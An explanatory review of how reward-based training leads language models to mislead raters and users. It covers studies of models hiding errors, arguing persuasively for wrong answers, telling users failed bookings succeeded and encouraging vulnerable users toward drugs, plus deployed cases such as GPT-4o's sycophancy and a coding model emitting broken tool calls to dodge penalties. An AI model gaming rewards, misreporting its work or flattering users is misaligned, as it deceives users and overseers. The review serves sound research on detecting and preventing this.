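Training against this score maximises how good the work looks. One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and not trying is worth 0. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention the package, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation failed and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried.

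| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 1.8 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.4 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, unless the rater thought that a blank log meant a hidden failure more than half the time. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the trained policy earns a higher apparent reward than the best policy and makes raters overestimate its work by more.

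Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose a successful installation that leaves no message is worth 4, while one with a detailed log is worth 3 because the user has to read it. A rater who thinks a blank log means success only half the time values it at 2, so the assistant learns to produce the detailed log. This is overjustification, in which a policy does worse work to avoid being underestimated. More trust doesn't solve the problem. A rater who thinks a blank log means success 90% of the time values it at 3.6, but an assistant that skips the installation also leaves a blank log, so it gets the same rating without risking an error message.

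Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to the rater without being best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best. They assume unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the rater. The argument also applies to DPO, since DPO fits the same choices.

A developer who knew what raters infer from each log could correct for those inferences. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with an artificial rater. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, while the corrected version chose the right one in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. But some information is missing from the comparisons. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, no number of comparisons can show how the rater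 values those two cases separately. Real raters also differ in what they infer, and nobody has a full description of their beliefs.

### An experiment with real raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people become worse at judging a model's work after the model is trained with RLHF. They chose two tasks where they could check the answers independently.

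In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on this task twice, once against a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once against a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the story.

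In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for competition-style problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, about 34 on average. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the training reward required a program to pass only the two simplest. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

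Each task used 250 questions, and raters earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the raters' judgements did:

| Setting | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
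| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than a coin toss would have. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

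The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, the reading model often undermined itself, for example by defending one answer and then switching to the other, and its invented evidence was sometimes nonsense. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, its reasoning errors were subtler, and it backed its claims with plausible invented statistics or selected passages from the story.

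The trained programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on running tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure let the rater find the mistake. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

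Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the raters also wrote simple tests.

### What happened when the reward was correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters judged a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than under the original rewards.

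This is good evidence that whether reinforcement learning makes a model more misleading depends on what it rewards. The flaws in the original rewards must have contributed. The programming comparison is cleaner than the reading one because both rewards came from tests and only the tests' strictness changed. In the reading task, the new reward ignored the model's argument, so training did not favour good ones. Many raters found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which counted as disapproval. The reading comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if a reward required both a correct answer and a good argument.

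It also shows that approval can be wrong in the other direction. A developer who compared the two training programs by approval alone could choose the one that taught the model less.

### A flaw in the experiment

A later check of the code considerably weakens the main result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models in the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the story.

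The policy also received little of each story, because the training code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In programming, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

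Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

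The missing text doesn't fully explain the original pattern. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The pattern therefore seems to depend also on the model or how it answered. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human raters. Even at 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the answers are wrong, and those answers could still have become more convincing.

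Wen and colleagues said that the reward model's limited information was deliberate, because real raters also lack the time to check long texts. They have a point, since a 5,000-token story takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed and the raters had three minutes. But three minutes is still enough to look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do if it isn't given the story.

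The human results still show that people accepted more of these particular models' mistakes after training, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that training will reward persuasive writing if a policy can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise one.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. These results fit the earlier evidence, but the fact that both increases happened together doesn't by itself show that the misleading language earned the higher ratings.

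### A susceptible few

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its conversations, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a model might do with that information.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of training, the new version of the chatbot went back to the users for more ratings. There were four kinds of conversation:

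- A user who wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, talks to a therapy chatbot. It learned to encourage the user.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- An undecided user asks whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
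- A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion. The chatbot learned to agree with even extreme views.

The booking conversations are a direct example of deceptive inflation. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training and was almost entirely harmless at the start in most of these settings.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into one group that rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour and another that rewarded sound advice. Background descriptions suggested that users in the first group were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while those in the second seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.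 The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares.

Such a small group is enough because the chatbot can learn to reply differently to its members than to everyone else. Suppose encouragement gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one with anybody else. Encouraging everyone would lose 0.96 points per conversation on average, but encouraging only the susceptible 2% would gain 0.02. That gain is tiny, but it comes without any loss from other users, so training can keep reinforcing the behaviour wherever the chatbot can tell the groups apart. The descriptions don't have to mention gullibility explicitly, since the result held with other differences between them.

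This also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with this share of susceptible users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

### Which safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when this data made up 75% of the total. But the models' scores on the standard safety tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was under control.

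They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data before each update. They tried a general instruction, written principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they trained against the flagged conversations instead of discarding them. These filters often helped, but none was consistently best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this more often than the false claims, and a real user would be less likely to notice it than a missing ticket.

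In therapy and politics, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations. The borderline ones that it classified as harmless still taught the chatbot to behave harmfully. Training can strengthen a habit even without its worst examples if milder examples also earn high ratings.

The weakest part of the study is its simulated users, which were language models whose instructions determined what they would reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice conversations were unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would give such ratings. That is plausible, since people in conflicts do rate sycophantic replies more highly, but nobody has measured how large the minority is for advice on drugs or violence. Williams and colleagues also cited Wen and colleagues' raters as support from real people, but that support is now weaker. Carroll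 worked on both this study and the later critique, which accepts that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The models were also small by current standards. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same behaviour, so it isn't specific to Llama, but it is hard to predict what much larger models would do. A more capable model can argue better for a wrong answer, but it can also earn more reward by being right, as the rerun with Llama 3.1 suggests. In the booking conversations, greater ability doesn't help the model complete the booking, because the tool fails whatever the model does.

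### Does the model intend to mislead?

These results can all occur without any intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by its effect on the rater's estimate and on the reward, so the robot hand meets the definition just as a chatbot would. Wen and colleagues call their effect "unintended" sophistry, referring to the developers' intentions rather than the model's.

To intend to mislead, a model would need to do something more, such as represent what the rater believes and choose its words to change that belief. Williams and colleagues' chatbot did treat people differently depending on how they were described, but a learned link between certain descriptions and certain replies would produce the same behaviour.

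Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It often showed a willingness to manipulate users for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it included an openly harmful motive. Training had not used this written reasoning, so the change in it was a side effect. They do not treat the reasoning as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its reply.

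Evidence from models' internal activity is just as inconclusive. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses this activity and works very well on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The detector did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own programming model. That model may have had no internal sign of deception, or the detector may have been built to pick up a different one.

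Developers who want to prevent the harm can often leave the question of intent for later, because a user with no ticket is stranded whether or not the model meant to mislead them. Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do in new situations. A model that pursued approval as a goal might find new ways to mislead people, whereas one that had only learned a habit would be more likely to mislead them in cases similar to those that training rewarded.

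### Helping raters see more

The white lines in the robot's scene worked because they gave evaluators the information they lacked. For text and code, researchers have tried to do the same by using other language models to point out flaws, write tests, break a task into smaller parts or argue for opposing answers.

The debate experiments that Wen and colleagues cite have mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. McAleese and colleagues (2024) report that critic models help catch bugs in code written by language models.

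Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work did not test assistance on subtle, misleading errors. The exception is a 2022 study of written critiques by Saunders and colleagues. This gap is serious because an aid that finds ordinary bugs may miss the ones that survive training for human approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns training on feedback from AI judges, so it doesn't fill the gap for human raters.

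Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the policy about what they can't see, though nobody yet knows how to make sure its answers are true. A less ambitious option is to combine many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything. In the booking example, a rater who could see the tool's error message would know at once that the chatbot was lying.

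## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Much of the evidence on flattery and misleading answers comes from small models or simulated users. A few companies have also described faults in their public products and traced them to the signals used in training.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. It completed the rollout the next day. The new version flattered users. OpenAI later said the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

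OpenAI had wanted the update to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive, according to its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Rewarding the model based on these clicks made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

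Changes that are safe separately can do harm together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total reward scores a flattering answer 0.25 points below a candid one, and that each of three changes gives the flattering answer another 0.1 points. Any one change leaves it 0.15 points behind, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy cuts the odds of flattery to about a fifth of their value under the reference policy. All three changes together put the flattering answer 0.05 points ahead, and the odds rise to about 65% above their reference value.

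Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had doubts, mainly about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and has since said this was "the wrong call".

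The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says these tests track metrics such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for earning more favourable clicks, so a good result on clicks would be little evidence that its advice had improved.

OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

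OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that the changes "may have played a part". The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which part. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one change, and it has not reported doing so. It did say that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

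### Hearts for saying goodbye

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a "Love" reaction, shown as a heart emoji. Users do this for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

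Meta first checked the reward model against live tests of ten earlier chat models. The correlation between the reward model's average score and the rate of hearts was 0.95, but Meta had not trained any of the ten models directly for hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, and varied only the weight on hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

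| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a second reward model, which the researchers had trained on annotators' comparisons. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained for hearts.

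The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then did so again after each further message. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation they enjoyed. This is causal Goodhart, because an enjoyable conversation leads to both the farewell and the heart, but an early farewell doesn't make a conversation enjoyable.

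The farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. If they still had twice the average chance of getting one, the extra farewells in the aggressive version would add about 0.002 percentage points to the rate of hearts, which rose by 0.028 points, from 0.100% to 0.128%. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

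The reward model therefore correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. The mistake would be treating hearts as a measure of quality. As with the robot hand, predicting people's reactions more accurately would not have helped.

When the researchers lowered the weight on hearts to 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the baseline. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, much as Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

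The cause is better established here than in any other disclosed case, because the versions differed in only one weight and users didn't choose which version they got. Even a small weight on users' reactions can noticeably change how a chatbot behaves. This result makes OpenAI's account of GPT-4o more plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Avoiding the tasks that might fail

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code.

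The training also taught Composer two ways of avoiding low rewards. One was to write broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model has to write a tool call in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away examples in which the call was invalid, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, an honest attempt at a task the model completes 30% of the time earns −0.4 points on average, while a broken call carries no penalty. At a 60% success rate, an honest attempt earns 0.2 points on average and is the better choice.

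Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. The second habit was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never penalised asking too many. While monitoring the model, Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall sharply, and it changed the reward.

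Ordinary reinforcement would produce both habits even if Composer didn't understand how it was scored, though Jackson and colleagues write as if it did. Their explanation of the broken calls is convincing because the fault follows directly from the rule for discarding data, but they don't report how often the fault occurred. In both cases the error was in how Cursor turned users' behaviour into a score, not in the users' judgement.

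They also argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate it. This is reasonable for code, where a missing edit is obvious. But the argument assumes that users object to the fault, and the people who tried the GPT-4o update before launch mostly seemed to like it.

### The goblin habit

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company checked its answers for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

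The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other responses. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference.

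To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A goblin metaphor is an easy way to sound playful, so using one earned the model extra reward whether or not it improved the answer.

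OpenAI does not say how it built this reward or whether human ratings produced it, so the case can't show anything about raters' tastes. It still shows the same weakness, because a reward for a hard-to-define quality favoured one superficial sign of playfulness.

Training applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words also became more common in answers without them, by nearly the same proportion as in Nerdy answers. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the share of Nerdy answers containing creature words rose from 2% to 8%, the share of other answers containing them would rise from 0.02% to 0.08%. One network writes both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely elsewhere. A KL penalty would do almost nothing to prevent the second increase, which adds only about 0.0005 nats to the KL divergence.

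The habit could also spread through reused answers, because developers often select answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for the next model's supervised fine-tuning. If some of these answers mention goblins, the next model mentions them more from the start and writes more such answers for later training. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

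GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. Training on reused answers is a plausible reason, but OpenAI has not reported training GPT-5.5 without them, so this explanation is less certain than the link between the Nerdy reward and the original habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

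### Public votes as a target

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It scores each model with a version of Bradley-Terry. A high ranking is good publicity, so developers have a reason to tune models for these votes.

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. This was not the version people could download. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reported that many users soon noticed that the two versions behaved very differently.

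LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also added the downloadable version to the site. According to AI News, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

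Meta replied that it often experimented with different versions and that this one was optimised for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically banned customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But the leaderboard didn't indicate that the result didn't apply to the model readers could download.

Chatbot Arena's own analysis suggests that the tuning may have changed the experimental Maverick's tone, emoji use and formatting. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and emojis seemed to help too. When Chatbot Arena adjusted statistically for all three features, the model fell in the ranking. The analysis is observational, so some of the cheerful answers may have won because they were also better.

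These statements show that Meta tuned the model for conversation, and LMArena describes the aim as human preference, but they don't show how Meta did it. Meta said in its announcement that Llama 4 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a light round of DPO, but it didn't give the rewards or data used for the experimental version. It is unclear whether Meta trained that version on votes or whether voters' preference for a certain tone influenced it in some other way.

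A provider could also raise its score by choosing among several versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model Meta then made public ranked second. Testing many models and publishing only the best is best-of-n applied to whole models, with voters in place of a reward model.

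Some of the gain from submitting many models and picking the best score would be luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 10. If 27 equally good models had errors of that size, the top scorer's result would on average be about 20 points too high.

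LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of this effect. It estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in after the release. The two estimates are compatible, because more votes mean smaller errors. LMArena also objects to a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that suggests gains of up to about 100 points, because the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the models' scores vary. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as 100 points from 10 models in one place and 50 points from 20 models in another.

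New votes can correct for luck, but not for a preference that voters share. LMArena argues that any larger gain has to come from a substantially better model, which follows only if votes measure quality. If voters like emojis and a developer chooses the version with the most emojis, further votes will confirm its lead. Singh and colleagues also tested two versions of one of their models, which scored 1059 and 1097. A developer could keep a gain of this kind after release, though the margins of error for these two scores overlapped slightly.

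In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on varying amounts of data from the site. As the share of this data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with prompts similar to the site's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result can't show how much the model would gain from human voters. The result still suggests that a model can improve on one site's kind of prompt without becoming much better at other tasks.

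Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena is defending its leaderboard. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. But it has promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has 2,000 new votes.

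### Why ordinary tests missed the faults

The rewards behind these cases were sensible starting points. Hearts and thumbs-up clicks often follow good answers, clarifying questions can prevent bad edits, and playful people do use odd metaphors. But each reward also left models an easy way to score well without behaving as intended, and training made that shortcut more common.

Meta's live test had the same weakness as OpenAI's because it counted the reactions that training had rewarded. Meta's researchers found the repeated goodbyes because they also read conversations and counted specific words. A separate helpfulness score fell as the number of hearts rose.

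Tests on fixed prompts can only find faults that somebody thought to look for, and the goblin habit did not cause a sudden drop in any test score. One goblin in an answer is harmless, so the fault was visible only across many answers. Suppose the word appears in one answer in 1,000 and then becomes 175% more common. A tester who reads 200 answers would see it an average of 0.2 times before the change and 0.55 times after, and would probably see none on either occasion.

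Small or brief live tests have similar limits. Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for Meta's 9.7% increase in hearts ran from 0.7% to 18.7%. A rarer reaction, such as a complaint about harmful advice, would take even more data to measure. Brief tests can also miss later reactions, since a compliment that pleases someone on the first day may irritate them after a month. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

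People's impressions were the first sign of both the GPT-4o problem and the goblins. A company can't act on every impression, since testers will also dislike harmless changes, but it can use them to decide what to count. Once somebody suspects a habit, the company can easily track how often a model's replies include a goodbye, a question or a refusal to edit a file.

The disclosed cases are also a biased sample, because somebody noticed each fault and a company or its critics chose to write about it. Goblins and repeated goodbyes are easy to notice, but a model that had become slightly more willing to confirm its users' mistakes, or more convincing when wrong, might satisfy them and never be investigated.

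## Can better reward models or other judges remove the problem?

The companies in these cases mostly repaired a reward after somebody noticed a fault. Researchers have also tried to build reward models that are harder to exploit, or to replace human ratings with another source of reward.

### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If their mistakes differ, an answer that one model overrates will usually get a modest score from the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, which lowers the reward when the models disagree.

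Suppose five reward models score three replies to a question about ending a lease, and the multiple is 0.5:

| Reply | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Fools one reward model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Fools all five | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

The average ranks the second reply above the sound one, because a single large error is enough to raise the second reply's average. The two cautious rules rank the second reply below the sound one. None of the rules helps with the third reply, because its five scores agree.

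Coste and colleagues tested the idea with a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

Best-of-n sampling showed no overoptimisation under either cautious rule, up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats). The plain average failed when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

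In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which considerably reduced quality.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human comparisons. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then turned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet in best-of-16 selection, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

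Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their mistakes, so an ensemble drawn from separate runs worked better. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n beat the starting policy 90% of the time with an ensemble from separate runs, 87.3% with an ensemble from one run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. But pretraining several models is expensive.

Because the zero of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, one member might score every answer to a certain prompt five points below the others, and its score would then always be the lowest. To counter this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

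Reinforcement learning against the ensemble still makes some habits more common. In the helpfulness comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so raters showed no particular liking for them. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. A policy trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long as before, while one trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

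Because the comparisons contain few answers of these kinds, each reward model has to extrapolate. All of them extrapolate in the same direction, so a rule that penalises disagreement between them does not penalise these answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues used two automatic judges and found more hacking with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the comparisons, than with a larger reward model trained on them. A judge trained on the same data as the reward model it checks probably shares some of the errors it is supposed to detect.

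### Removing shortcuts inside one reward model

Duan and colleagues try to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single network. Their Bayesian reward model computes features of each answer and uses weights to turn them into a score. They treat both the features and the weights as uncertain quantities that can't be negative and are probably close to zero unless the comparisons provide good evidence otherwise. Each answer then activates only a few features, and many features get almost no weight.

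They compared their reward model with an ordinary one on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for theirs, although theirs was given no instruction to ignore length. Both models had 2 billion parameters and were trained on 40,000 comparisons.

Duan and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters against a larger version of their reward model. Two experts then compared its answers with the untrained model's on 50 prompts. On average, they preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the untrained one 31%, and the rest were ties. The margin was much smaller for one expert than for the other, at 52% to 42%.

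Tests with people are rare in this field, but this one is too small to settle much. It also shows only that training helped. To show that the new reward model prevented hacking, the experts would have had to compare the trained model with one trained against an ordinary reward model.

### Looking for exploits before training

A developer can also search for weaknesses in a reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the Hacker, to score highly on a fixed reward model without being caught by a small classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor is trained alongside the Hacker to distinguish its exploits from good answers, using the reward model's internal numbers rather than the text.

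The main training then replaces each score with

score × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

where the Auditor supplies the probability and γ controls the severity. With γ at 2, an answer that scores 0.9 keeps 0.73 if the Auditor thinks it 90% likely to be genuine, but only 0.04 if the Auditor thinks it 20% likely. The rule only makes sense for positive scores, because moving a negative score towards zero would raise it.

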